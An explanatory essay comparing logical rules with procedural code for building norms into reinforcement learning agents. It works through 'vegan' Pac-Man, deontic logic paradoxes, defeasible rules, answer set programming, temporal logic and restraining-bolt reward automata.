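# Logical Specifications and Procedural Code for Shaping Learning Agents

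## Declarative rules, ordinary programs and learning agents

A learning agent is a computer program that improves its behaviour through experience. People often want these agents to respect norms, such as laws, ethical principles and the customs of a road or workplace. A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. Unlike a physical limit, such as a mountain blocking a car's path, a norm is something the agent can violate, for example by running a red light.

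To make a program take account of a norm, a developer has to write the norm in a form that a computer can process. One option is a declarative specification, which states what must, may or must not hold but not how to compute or achieve it. The other is procedural code, which sets out, in order, the steps that produce a result, such as the score an agent receives for its latest move. Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically, prefer logical rules, arguing that people can read, change and check rules more easily than programs. The strength of this argument depends partly on how a learning agent uses its score.

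### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The arcade game Pac-Man is a convenient example. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), found two papers in which the agent has to play "vegan" Pac-Man, where eating ghosts counts as wrong.

In that version, Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which move at random. Each pellet earns 10 points, clearing the maze wins the game and earns another 500, and each move loses 1 point. The ghosts normally eat Pac-Man on contact, but after he swallows a power pellet they become "scared", and he can eat them for 200 points each. The highest score is in general 2170, or 1370 for a player who eats no ghosts. Following the norm therefore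 lowers a perfect player's score by 800 points, more than a third of the total, so an agent that maximizes only the score has a strong incentive to break it.

The game's state consists of where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, which pellets remain, and whether the ghosts are scared. At each step the agent picks an action (North, South, East, West or Stop), then the game moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. A Markov decision process, or MDP, models this kind of environment using the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. It assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

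A good policy looks further ahead than the next reward. The usual target is the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a scared ghost that Pac-Man can reach on its third move is worth 0.9² × 200 = 162 points now. A pellet in the next cell is worth 10. The agent goes for the ghost.

To compare actions in this way, the agent needs an estimate of what each one leads to. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted sum that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every move:

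Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward plus its best prospects in the new state) and its old one. The step size α sets how much of this difference each update removes. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. As Vishwanath and colleagues explain, a table of all Q-values becomes impractical for a game with as many states as chess, so a neural network estimates the values instead.

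This procedure does not represent norms explicitly. If a norm enters through the reward, the agent receives it as a number, and training spreads the effect of that number over thousands of Q-values or network weights. The trained policy contains neither logical rules nor lines of code from the specification. Someone who reads the specification, in either notation, can therefore see what was asked of the agent but not what it learned.

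### An argument older than learning agents

The words "declarative" and "procedural" come from a dispute about how to put knowledge into machines. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, observed that people instruct computers mainly with sequences of imperative sentences, and instruct one another mainly with declarative sentences that describe a situation, plus a few imperatives for what they want. McCarthy saw advantages in both. A machine carries out imperatives faster, because the procedure is already there, and it needs no previous knowledge to do so. With declarative sentences, the machine can work out consequences for itself. Their meaning also depends much less on their order, which makes afterthoughts easier to add, and the instructor needs to know less about the current state of the system. The idea that rules are easier to revise than code goes back at least to this list,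 where it was an expectation about a program McCarthy was proposing, the "advice taker".

By the early 1970s both styles had supporters. Carl Hewitt, who designed the programming language Planner, wanted to express all knowledge as procedures. Bobrow (1975), in *Dimensions of Representation*, stated the extreme version of that view as the thesis that knowing is knowing how to. Philosophers had made a similar distinction, so Rapaport (2001) opens *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* with Gilbert Ryle's essay "Knowing How and Knowing That".

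*Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) places programs and formal logic at opposite poles and describes what each gains and loses. In predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", the fact that all dogs are animals takes one line. It is valid whatever else the system contains, and can be used to answer any later question. A procedure for squaring a number, by contrast, runs exactly when another procedure calls it. Programs waste no time deciding what to do next, but a change to one subroutine can upset all the others that use it. Logic is more modular but slower. According to Winograd, the theorem provers of the time were limited to fewer than a hundred facts, and often to fewer than ten. Those figures are half a century old and shouldn't be applied to current solvers, but the trade-off is still recognisable.

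Bobrow also pointed out that a formal proof leaves a chain of intermediate formulas, so anyone can look up which facts support a conclusion. A specialised procedure returns its result without a justification, and the only assurance is that somebody once proved the program correct, or at least debugged it. However, Bobrow noted that the guarantee logicians prize most, that the system will eventually prove whatever follows from its facts, holds only "given enough time", which is often unavailable.

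Kowalski (1979), in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, proposes separating logic from control within a program, rather than choosing logic over programs. On this account, an algorithm has a logic component, the knowledge used to solve a problem, and a control component, the strategy for using that knowledge. The logic determines what the algorithm means, while the control affects only its efficiency. Kowalski argues that programs would more often be correct, and would be easier to improve and modify, if programmers identified the two components and kept them separate in the program text.

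These authors were all writing about knowledge, such as knowledge of dogs, blocks on a table or the solution of a problem. A norm is about how things ought to be, and it stays in force even when things are not that way. Whether the old advantages carry over to norms is therefore a separate question, and even a small example makes the answer less obvious.

### One norm in two notations

Here is a reward function for Pac-Man that includes the ban on eating ghosts. It compares the state of the game before and after a move.

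```
def reward(before, move, after):
    points = -1
    if ate_pellet(before, after):
        points += 10
    if maze_cleared(after):
        points += 500
    if ate_ghost(before, after):
        points += 200     # the game's own bonus
        points -= 1000    # the norm
    return points
```

And here is the same norm as a rule, in a simplified notation where the arrow means "normally":

```
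vegan:  ghost(G)  =>  forbidden(eat(G))
```

Somebody had to choose the penalty of 1000 in the code, a number that the rule does not contain. With a penalty of 150, the agent would still gain 50 points from each ghost it ate, so the norm would have no effect. With 250, it would lose 50 points per ghost but, leaving discounting aside, would still eat one to avoid a detour of more than fifty moves. The reward function thus expresses the prohibition as a penalty that other gains can outweigh. The rule looks simpler because it contains no such number, but anyone who wants to train an agent on it has to find one elsewhere.

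Now suppose the norm acquires an exception: Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost. In the code, the programmer finds the line with the penalty and puts a condition in front of it:

```
        if ghost_colour(before, after) != "orange":
            points -= 1000
```

In the rule notation, the author leaves the first line alone and adds two more:

```
vegetarian:  orange(G)  =>  permitted(eat(G))
vegetarian > vegan
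```

The last line gives the exception priority over the ban. This is the afterthought McCarthy had in mind, and the rules handle it slightly better than the edited code does. They cover each ghost separately, so if Pac-Man eats both in a single move, eating the blue one is still forbidden. The edited code checks only one colour, so the result in that case depends on which colour `ghost_colour` returns. A loop over the eaten ghosts would avoid the problem, so it is a flaw in this code rather than a limitation of code in general.

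McCarthy's advantage, the ease of adding an exception, also depends on using a logic built to handle exceptions. In classical logic, the new lines would create a contradiction, from which any statement can be deduced. Bobrow gave the standard illustration of a system that holds that all birds can fly, that ostriches are birds and that ostriches cannot fly. One remedy is to read "all" as "all, unless I tell you about an exception", but then the standard proof procedures no longer apply. The rules above use this remedy. They are defeasible, meaning that each holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it, and they need a special logic with its own reasoning software.

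A different exception causes trouble in both notations because it requires memory of earlier events. Suppose the ban lapses for the rest of the game once Pac-Man has eaten one ghost. The reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the states before and after the latest move, and those states don't record whether Pac-Man ate a ghost earlier. The rule can include a condition such as `already_eaten`, but some software has to keep its value up to date.

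Both versions also use the word "eat" without defining it. Pac-Man can only move in four directions or stop, so someone has to specify which moves count as eating, for example that a move north does when a scared ghost is within reach of the northern cell. How well the norm works depends on that definition.

### A series of forms

Between the rule and the reward function lie forms that belong fully to neither side. The example passes through four of them.

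The rule `forbidden(eat(G))` is deontic, meaning that it states what is forbidden, obligatory or permitted. It specifies the least, leaving open how Pac-Man avoids eating the ghosts and what happens if Pac-Man fails to avoid it.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of events with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". In the notation of the Oxford thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025), the ban becomes `G !eat`, which means that no eating occurs at any point in the history. The formula is true of some histories and false of others, but it doesn't specify what to do about the false ones. The formula `!eat U cleared` bans eating ghosts until the maze is clear, but it also requires the maze to be cleared, because "until" requires the second condition to come true at some point. Any game that Pac-Man fails to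 win therefore makes the formula false as well.

A reward machine is an automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads events one at a time, and it gives rewards as it moves between states. The lapsing ban needs only two states. In the first, the event "eat" brings a penalty of 1000 points and moves the machine to the second, where eating brings no penalty. The last in the series is the reward function written in a programming language, with variables, loops and any other features the programmer wants.

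Shao draws the line between the second form and the third. An LTL formula is declarative because it specifies what should happen, while a reward machine is procedural because it defines how the agent should be rewarded. Shao also counts the ω-automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences of events, as procedural. But software can translate any LTL formula into an ω-automaton, so on this view the same specification is declarative before translation and procedural afterward. A reward machine also looks rather declarative compared with Python code, since it is a small table of states and rewards. The labels make sense as comparisons between similar forms, and an argument for "declarative" norms is hard to test unless it names the two forms it compares.

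Even a single text can fall on both sides. Programs in the language Prolog consist of facts and if-then clauses, where `:-` reads "if" and the comma reads "and":

```
above(X, Y) :- on(X, Y).
above(X, Y) :- on(X, Z), above(Z, Y).
```

The rule "X is above Y if X is on Y, or if X is on some Z that is above Y" can be read as logic or as a program. As logic, it defines a relation between blocks in a stack. The program uses it to find out whether X is above Y. It first checks whether X is directly on Y and, if not, finds the block under X and checks whether that block is above Y. Winograd similarly described Planner's theorems as attempts to bridge the gap between logic and programs.

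The two readings can differ. Swapping the two conditions in the second clause leaves the logical meaning unchanged, but Prolog then searches forever when asked whether the bottom block is above the top one, where the original version answers no. Control can therefore determine whether an answer arrives at all, whereas in Kowalski's formula it affects only efficiency. Anyone writing Prolog rules sometimes has to consider the order of execution.

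Logical notation by itself also doesn't keep a norm separate from everything else. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) criticises a logic program by Pereira and colleagues that rules out intentional killing. The ban is written as a rule, but so is the information that a particular action amounts to intentional killing, which the programmers entered by hand for each action. The input therefore already contained the verdict, and every new scenario needed a new program, which is a common complaint about code. Berreby and colleagues instead use two models that contain no ethics, one of events and one of causation, and add two ethical models on top, one for what is good and one for what is right. They wrote all four in Answer Set Programming, a logic-programming language, but the separation came from the design,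 which a programmer could copy in Python.

### Where a norm can act

Designers choose where to apply a norm in the system as well as how to write it, and they have three options. The norm can shape the reward during training, as in the function above. It can filter actions, with some component removing the moves that would break the norm before each move and the policy choosing among the rest. Or it can be used to judge past behaviour, by examining a record of what an agent did and reporting the violations. Berreby and colleagues mention using their rules in this last way, to appraise the behaviour of others, as well as to choose the agent's own course of action.

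Researchers who want learning agents to behave ethically usually modify the reward. Vishwanath and colleagues narrowed 605 search results to a few dozen papers and sorted them by which component the researchers had modified. They list 22 papers under the reward function, eight under the policy and one under the set of available actions, with some papers in more than one group.

The notation a norm is written in and the place where it is applied are independent choices. Software can turn a declarative rule into a reward, and a programmer can write a filter as a single if-statement in ordinary code. Comparing a declarative rule in a filter with a coded penalty in a reward function therefore varies both notation and place. If Pac-Man's owner lifts the ban on orange ghosts, a filter applies the change at the next move, while an agent trained on the old reward keeps avoiding them until it is retrained.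 This difference comes from where the norm is applied, so it would remain if both norms were written in Python.

Clean comparisons are rare. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams share very few test environments and mostly compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics, seldom with one that has its ethics in another form.

### What advocates claim for logical rules

The case for writing norms as logical rules consists of five claims, each of them a comparison with code:

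1. **Inspection.** People can see what a rule requires more easily than they can see what a program does.
2. **Revision.** People can add, withdraw or override a rule without rewriting the others.
3. **Verification.** Software can check a set of rules for contradictions and prove whether a system complies with them.
4. **Separation.** Rules keep norms apart from control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps, so that either can change without the other.
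5. **Compilation.** Software can translate rules into rewards, so that nobody has to devise the reward function by hand.

Logical specifications also have three drawbacks. Their expressivity is limited, because a logic has a fixed vocabulary and some norms do not fit into it. Some logics are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question about what follows from a set of rules. Even an algorithm that is certain to find the answer may take too long for an agent that has to act now.

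## How logic states duties, exceptions and breaches

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false. If a program's facts include "nobody eats a ghost" and Pac-Man eats one, the facts contradict each other, and somebody has to delete one. But a ban on eating ghosts has to stay in force after Pac-Man breaks it, because people need it to say what went wrong.

Norms also interact in ways that descriptions do not. An exception can override a norm, as with the orange ghost. Two norms can conflict, as when a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must also take a sick child to hospital. Some norms, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only when someone breaks another norm. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to make sure the medicine cabinet is full and, if it isn't, ought to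 see that an order goes out next.

Logicians developed deontic logic for reasoning about norms. Its central early figure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, was Georg Henrik von Wright, who published in 1951. Deontic logic adds an operator O, "it is obligatory that", and treats a prohibition as an obligation not to do something. O(p) doesn't imply that p is true, so O(p) and "not p" can hold together, and that combination is a violation. The best-known system, Standard Deontic Logic, includes two further principles:

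1. If p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q).
2. If O(p), then not O(not p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) goes through standard examples in which these principles lead to paradoxical conclusions. By the first principle, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, which someone could fulfil by burning it. By the second, the dinner and the sick child produce a contradiction, from which it follows that everything is obligatory.

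### The gentle murder

The best-known trouble case combines a ban with a duty that follows its breach. James Forrester published it in 1984. Smith ought not to murder Jones. If Smith does murder Jones, Smith ought to do it gently. Smith murders Jones. A direct translation into Standard Deontic Logic goes wrong in a few lines:

```
1. O(not murder)                      the ban
2. if murder, then O(gentle murder)   the duty after a breach
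3. murder                             the fact
4. O(gentle murder)                   from 2 and 3
5. O(murder)                          from 4: a gentle murder is a murder
6. not O(not murder)                  from 5, by the second principle
```

Line 6 contradicts line 1, and line 5 is absurd by itself, yet the three English sentences seem consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* identifies this mismatch as the paradox. The teaching notes in Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 2* explain that a logic should accept all three sentences because people distinguish between ideal, sub-ideal and bad situations, and a killing that must count as wrong can still be more or less wrong.

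Putting the whole conditional inside the operator, as O(if murder, then gentle), removes the contradiction, but the formula then adds nothing to the ban on murder. "Not murder" logically implies both "if murder, then gentle" and "if murder, then brutal", so by the first principle the ban creates both duties.

In ordinary code the case is easy:

```
if murder:
    points -= 1000
    if not gentle:
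        points -= 200
```

The program subtracts 1000 points for a gentle murder, 1200 for a brutal one and none if the agent doesn't murder, which is the ranking people want. The paradox doesn't arise because the program never infers one duty from another. Code handles this case better than the standard logic does, and anyone who prefers rules needs a different logic.

Procedural code doesn't show clearly what kind of norm each condition expresses. In an example that Hatschka and colleagues discuss, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The rule that the fence must be white is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so an inland cottage with a white fence still breaks the first norm. The rule about seaside cottages is an exception, so a fence there breaks no norm and can be any colour. In a reward function, both rules would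 appear as conditions next to a penalty, and a reader would have to work out from the arithmetic whether some penalty remains. A comment would help, but no software checks that comments are correct.

A logic can also treat a breach as an exception. Many systems for reasoning with exceptions give priority to the more specific rule, so a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that this principle can interfere with the possibility of violating a norm. "If you murder, murder gently" is more specific than "do not murder", so a logic that always gave priority to the more specific rule would treat the murder as an exception and cancel the ban.

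### Defeasible deontic logic

In defeasible deontic logic, authors state priorities themselves. They write down facts, rules and priorities, and a theorem prover called SPINdle works out which obligations follow. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) defines the types of rule:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. Whenever its conditions hold, so does its conclusion.
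- A defeasible rule (⇒), like the ban on eating ghosts, gives way to evidence to the contrary.
- A defeater (⇝) never establishes anything. It only stops a defeasible rule from establishing the opposite, which makes it suitable for permissions.

The priorities, again written with >, make up the superiority relation. Some rules, called regulative rules, create obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Others, called constitutive rules, have the form "x counts as y in context c". *Enforcing Ethical Goals over Reinforcement-Learning Policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses constitutive rules to define which of Pac-Man's moves count as eating a ghost. The definition is cautious, so any move that could lead to eating a ghost counts as eating it.

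Here is a small rule set in a simplified version of this notation. The ban and the exception for orange ghosts appeared earlier. The third rule is new and forbids a second ghost of any colour.

```
vegan:       ghost(G)                 ⇒  must not eat(G)
vegetarian:  orange(G)                ⇝  eat(G)
fasting:     ghost(G), already_eaten  ⇒  must not eat(G)
fasting > vegetarian

north:       scared(G), north_range(G), must not eat(G)
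                                      →  must not move north
```

A proof of an obligation has three phases. The first is to find a strict or defeasible rule for the obligation whose conditions hold. The second is to list every rule that supports the opposite. The third is to counter each of those rules, either by showing that its conditions do not hold or by finding a stronger rule for the obligation whose conditions do.

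Suppose a scared orange ghost is directly north of Pac-Man, who has eaten no ghosts so far. In the first phase of trying to prove that eating it is forbidden, `vegan` supports the ban. In the second, `vegetarian` opposes it. The third phase requires a way to defeat `vegetarian`, but the ghost is orange, so that rule's condition holds, and the only stronger rule, `fasting`, doesn't apply yet. The proof therefore fails. Without the ban, `north` doesn't apply, so Pac-Man may move north.

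If Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, the first two phases go as before, but `fasting` now applies and beats `vegetarian`, so the ban holds and moving north is forbidden. The rule that answers the objection does not have to be the one that opened the argument. If the ghost is blue, the condition of `vegetarian` fails and nothing opposes the ban. `vegetarian` does not need to rank above `vegan`, because an unanswered defeater is enough to block a proof.

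The same norms fit into a short function:

```
def may_eat(ghost, already_eaten):
    return ghost.colour == "orange" and not already_eaten
```

The procedural code gives the right answer in every case, but only because the programmer worked out the conflict beforehand, and it doesn't show which norm was the default and which the exception. The difference between logic and code matters more when nobody has foreseen a conflict. If two defeasible rules demand opposite actions and neither has priority, the logic establishes neither obligation, while a chain of `if` and `elif` statements runs the branch for the first condition that is true. The logic isn't necessarily safer, because an agent with no established obligation is free to take either action. But SPINdle's log records which rules applied and which were defeated, whereas a programmer would have to add such a record to the code.

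Logic can also express contrary-to-duty obligations, though this takes some effort. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so standing still. They also had to reformulate the rules about which moves count as eating and rank each of these above the ban. They tested the new rule on a recorded position with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the northwest, where every available action counted as eating. Their software recommended only Stop, because stopping broke one norm while moving west or east broke two. In a reward function, the equivalent is an extra penalty for moving while eating.

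A secondary duty, which applies only once a primary duty is broken, is awkward to test in any notation because an agent that behaves well never triggers it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests one by forcing the agent to move north, which breaks the primary duty, and then checking whether the secondary duty holds from there.

### Answer sets and interchangeable ethics

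Answer Set Programming is another way to handle exceptions. A programmer writes rules that describe a problem, and a solver returns answer sets, which are consistent collections of conclusions. The word `not` means "there is no evidence that", so a conclusion can hold by default and stop holding when new facts are added.

Berreby and colleagues, whose separation of ethics from the rest of the program came up earlier, pass information through their four models in a fixed order. The action model simulates each possible action and records what happens. From that record, the causal model works out which events are consequences of the action. A theory of the Good then marks those consequences as good or bad and gives them weights, and a theory of the Right decides whether the action is permissible. For act utilitarianism, which requires the action with the best overall consequences, a slightly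 renamed version of their rule is:

```
forbidden(A) :- total(A, N), total(B, M), N < M.
```

An action is forbidden if some other action has a higher total.

Their test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, beta cures 30 and kills 25, and gamma cures 50 and kills 30. But 30 of gamma's cures depend on organs from the patients it kills. Berreby and colleagues judged the treatments twice, first with helpfulness as the good to promote and then with the right to life. These are some of the treatments that came out as permissible:

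| Theory of the Right | Good: helpfulness | Good: right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | gamma | alpha |
| Benefits must not fall short of costs | beta, gamma | alpha, beta, gamma |
| Doctrine of double effect | beta | alpha, beta |
| Ban on killing | none | none |

The utilitarian rule is the same in both versions, but its ranking of the three treatments reverses. Under helpfulness, only cures and deaths count, so the totals are −5, 5 and 20, and alpha comes last. The rights version treats any event that involves people and doesn't violate the right as good, so patients whose condition stays the same count in a treatment's favour. The totals become 60, 50 and 40, and alpha wins.

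Interchangeable Python functions could produce the same table. The logical version has a compact notation for exceptions, but it can hide mistakes. In the published listing, the cost-benefit test is named `benCosts`, but one condition of the doctrine of double effect refers to it as `benefitsCosts`. A solver can't derive anything under the wrong name, so the condition would never take effect, and alpha would be permissible under helpfulness. The published results list alpha as impermissible, so the program that Berreby and colleagues ran presumably had the right name. In Python, calling a nonexistent function stops the program with an error.

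Hatschka and colleagues use answer sets differently, with weak constraints, which the solver may violate at a cost. Each constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises costs at the highest level before it considers the next. For the parent's dilemma, they put helping the child on level 3 and dinner on level 2, and the single answer is to help the child. They also give each kind of norm its own pattern. Leaving out weights and levels, these are:

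```
duty:              :~ -O(a).
with exception:    :~ -O(a), not Exception.
contrary-to-duty:  :~ -Do(a), -O(b).
```

The minus sign means "not". The first line penalizes any answer in which a is not obligatory, and the last penalizes any answer in which the agent fails to do a and b is not obligatory. A reader can see whether a condition is an exception or the response to a breach, which the nested penalties did not show. But someone again has to choose numbers, in this case the levels and weights, much as someone had to choose the penalty of 1000. The levels guarantee that no number of missed dinners outweighs the child, which a sum of penalties does not. Code can also guarantee this by comparing lists of penalties item by item instead of adding them up.

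Duties that extend over time fit this format less well, and Hatschka and colleagues suggest adding temporal logic for them. Their example is "See to it that the child stays dry". An agent with this duty may have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming, as well as avoid pouring water on the child.

### Time, and why "always" is not "ought"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a trace, a sequence of steps with a list of what is true at each one. Besides the usual "and", "or" and "not" (written `!`), it has these operators:

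- `X p`: p is true at the next step.
- `p U q`: q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.
- `F p`: p is true now or at some later step.
- `G p`: p is true now and at every later step.
- `p R q`: q stays true up to and including the step at which p becomes true, or forever if p never does.

Only the temporal operators X and U are basic. `F p` is short for `true U p`, `G p` for `!F !p`, and `p R q` for `!(!p U !q)`. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but applies to finite traces, such as those of a game that ends, instead of infinite ones.

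*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) shows the problems with reading a formula such as `G !eat` as "eating ghosts is forbidden". If we use `G !a` to forbid a, then a breach is `G !a & a`, which means that a never happens and is happening now. This is always false, so a duty that depends on the breach never comes into force. Deontic logic usually defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so permission becomes the negation of `G !a`, which is `F a`, meaning that a happens at some point. A court order that permits the collection of data would thus mean that somebody will collect the data.

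Governatori builds a fictional Privacy Act around this. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but a collector can make up for the offence by destroying the information unread. It also forbids collecting medical information, except by those permitted to collect personal information. A company with no court order collects both kinds and destroys the personal information unread. The medical collection is still illegal, and about a dozen legal professionals Governatori consulted agreed without hesitation. Under the LTL version, however, the company is compliant, even with a special operator for making amends. The company collected personal information, so `F a` is true, and the formulas treat the offence as a permission. Governatori notes that this refutes one formalisation, not every use of LTL.

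Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no LTL formula can both express "p is obligatory when q" and be true of exactly the traces that comply with this obligation. If such a formula existed, its negation would express "p is not obligatory when q". That is a permission, which no trace can violate, so the negation would be true of every trace. A trace that complies with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

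The proof depends on the rule that negating an obligation produces a permission. A formula that only separates compliant traces from the others doesn't need this property, so `G(q -> p)` is enough. It means that whenever q is true, p is true. An exception can be added to the formula's condition, as in `G((q & !exception) -> p)`. The author has to change the original line to do this, just as they would to add an extra `if` in code.

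Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder, because one formula has to sort every trace into "compliant" or "not compliant". Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni illustrate this with a merchant who should stay out of dangerous areas and, if in one, should negotiate with the bandits. If the formula requires full compliance, the merchant is stuck near home, since every way out passes through a dangerous area. If negotiating excuses entering a dangerous area, the merchant's best route goes through both such areas, including one that could be avoided. A single formula would likewise have to class gentle murder as either equal to brutal murder or acceptable.

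### Formulas for violations

A more recent approach gives each norm a separate penalty and a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks that norm. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who reduced obligations to plain statements about what counts as a violation. For the gentle murder, the formulas are `F murder` and `F(murder & !gentle)`. With penalties of 1000 and 200, the totals are the same as in the nested code. The proof above doesn't apply to these formulas because they describe breaches, not obligations. The penalties provide the ranking that LTL lacks.

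Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, give formulas for different kinds of norm, and Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, use the same ones. The letter a stands for what the norm requires, b for the situation that triggers it, and d for a deadline:

| Norm | Formula | True when |
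|---|---|---|
| Immediate: a whenever b | `F(b & !a)` | b occurs without a |
| Maintenance: after b, keep a true until d | `F(b & (!d U !a))` | a fails too early |
| Achievement: after b, do a before d | `F(b & (!a U d))` | d arrives and a has not happened |
| Permission: a is not required if c also holds | `F(b & c & !a)` | the exception applies |

The last formula describes an exemption from the first norm, not a breach. Unlike an exception written into the norm's condition, it leaves the original formula unchanged, but another part of the system has to connect the exemption to the penalty it cancels.

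In Pac-Man, a maintenance obligation could forbid eating ghosts after Pac-Man eats a power pellet until the ghosts recover. It is violated if `F(power & (!recovered U eat))` is true. An achievement obligation could require Pac-Man, after eating a ghost, to stop for one move before eating another pellet. It is violated if `F(eat & (!stop U pellet))` is true. If the game ends before Pac-Man eats another pellet, the second obligation is not violated, because `U` ("until") requires the deadline to arrive.

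The achievement obligation takes a few more lines in ordinary code, including a variable that records whether Pac-Man still has to stop:

```
if ate_ghost:
    owes_stop = True
if stopped:
    owes_stop = False
if ate_pellet and owes_stop:
    points -= 300
    owes_stop = False
```

In both the formula and the code, if Pac-Man eats a ghost and a pellet in a single move, he breaks the norm immediately, with no chance to stop. To allow for this case, one can add the "next" operator to the formula, `F(eat & X(!stop U pellet))`, or move the first two lines of the code to the end. The problem is hard to spot because it depends on the order of the statements in the code and on the exact definition of U in the formula, which allows the deadline to arrive at the first step.

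So code can express norms with deadlines, but the author has to manage the memory. Some formal models of norms also make this memory explicit. *How to Formalize Different Types of Norms in Multi-agent Systems* describes a model in which an activating event creates an obligation or prohibition, and software tracks its state over time, much as `owes_stop` does here. An author who writes the LTLf formula instead can leave this bookkeeping to a translator, which produces an automaton whose states record whether Pac-Man still has to stop.

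## From formulas to rewards

An automaton that tracks a norm doesn't train anything by itself. Someone has to connect it to the agent's environment and attach a penalty to it. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, showed how to make this connection for agents that learn by reinforcement. For norms, the steps are:

1. An author writes a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm.
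2. A translator turns the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the histories that make it true.
3. Software runs the automaton alongside the environment and treats the two as one larger environment, called the product.
4. The agent loses r points whenever the automaton enters an accepting state.
5. An ordinary algorithm, such as Q-learning, trains the agent on the product.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 are automatic. Step 1 needs an author, and step 4 needs a number.

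### A merchant with a deadline

In their 2025 paper on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues return to the merchant who has to deal with bandits. The merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market on the far side of the map. One norm says that, after leaving home, the merchant must reach the market before sundown. This is an achievement obligation, with the violation formula

`F(at_home & (!at_market U sundown))`

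A labelling function, the component that says which propositions are true at each step, tells the automaton whether the merchant is at home or at the market and whether the sun is down. The automaton needs three states:

| Current state | What is true now | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| free | at home, sun up | due |
| free | at home, sun down | violated |
| free | anything else | free |
| due | sun down | violated |
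| due | at the market, sun up | free |
| due | anything else | due |

When the merchant leaves home in the morning, the automaton moves from "free" to "due". If the merchant reaches the market in the afternoon, the automaton returns to "free", and the sunset has no effect. If the sun sets while the merchant is still on the road, the automaton moves to "violated" and the agent loses r points. A merchant who arrives at the same step as sunset is also late, because the formula requires the merchant to have been at the market at an earlier step.

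An automaton for this formula would normally stay in "violated" forever after the first breach, so it could not detect a second. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset it after each breach. After a breach of an immediate or achievement obligation, it returns to its initial state. After a breach of a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, because the duty is still in force.

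The reset has a side effect that is hard to see in the formula. A merchant who is late on the road incurs a penalty once, but one who stays at home after dark incurs it at every step, because being at home creates the duty and darkness violates it immediately.

The same reward takes a few lines of ordinary code:

```
if at_home:
    due = True
if due and sundown:
    points -= r
    due = False
elif at_market:
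    due = False
```

This code gives the same penalties as the automaton, including the repeated ones at home. But it is incomplete, because the variable `due` is inside the reward function, where the agent can't observe it.

### Why the product works

When the merchant is on the road one step before sunset, the next step brings a penalty of r points if the merchant has come straight from home, and no penalty if the merchant has already been to the market. The position and time of day are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the reward on their own. The reward is therefore not Markovian, but Q-learning requires a Markovian reward.

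The product solves this by adding the automaton's state to the environment's. If s is the environment's state and q the automaton's, the agent now learns from the pair (q, s). For an action a that leads to s′, the product has these probabilities and rewards:

P′((q, s), a, (q′, s′)) = P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′, and 0 otherwise

R′ = R − r if the automaton enters "violated", and R otherwise

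The merchant's two situations are now different states, (due, road) and (free, road), with different Q-values. The reward is Markovian again because q contains everything about the past that affects future penalties. With several norms, each has its own automaton, and the state becomes (q₁, …, qₙ, s).

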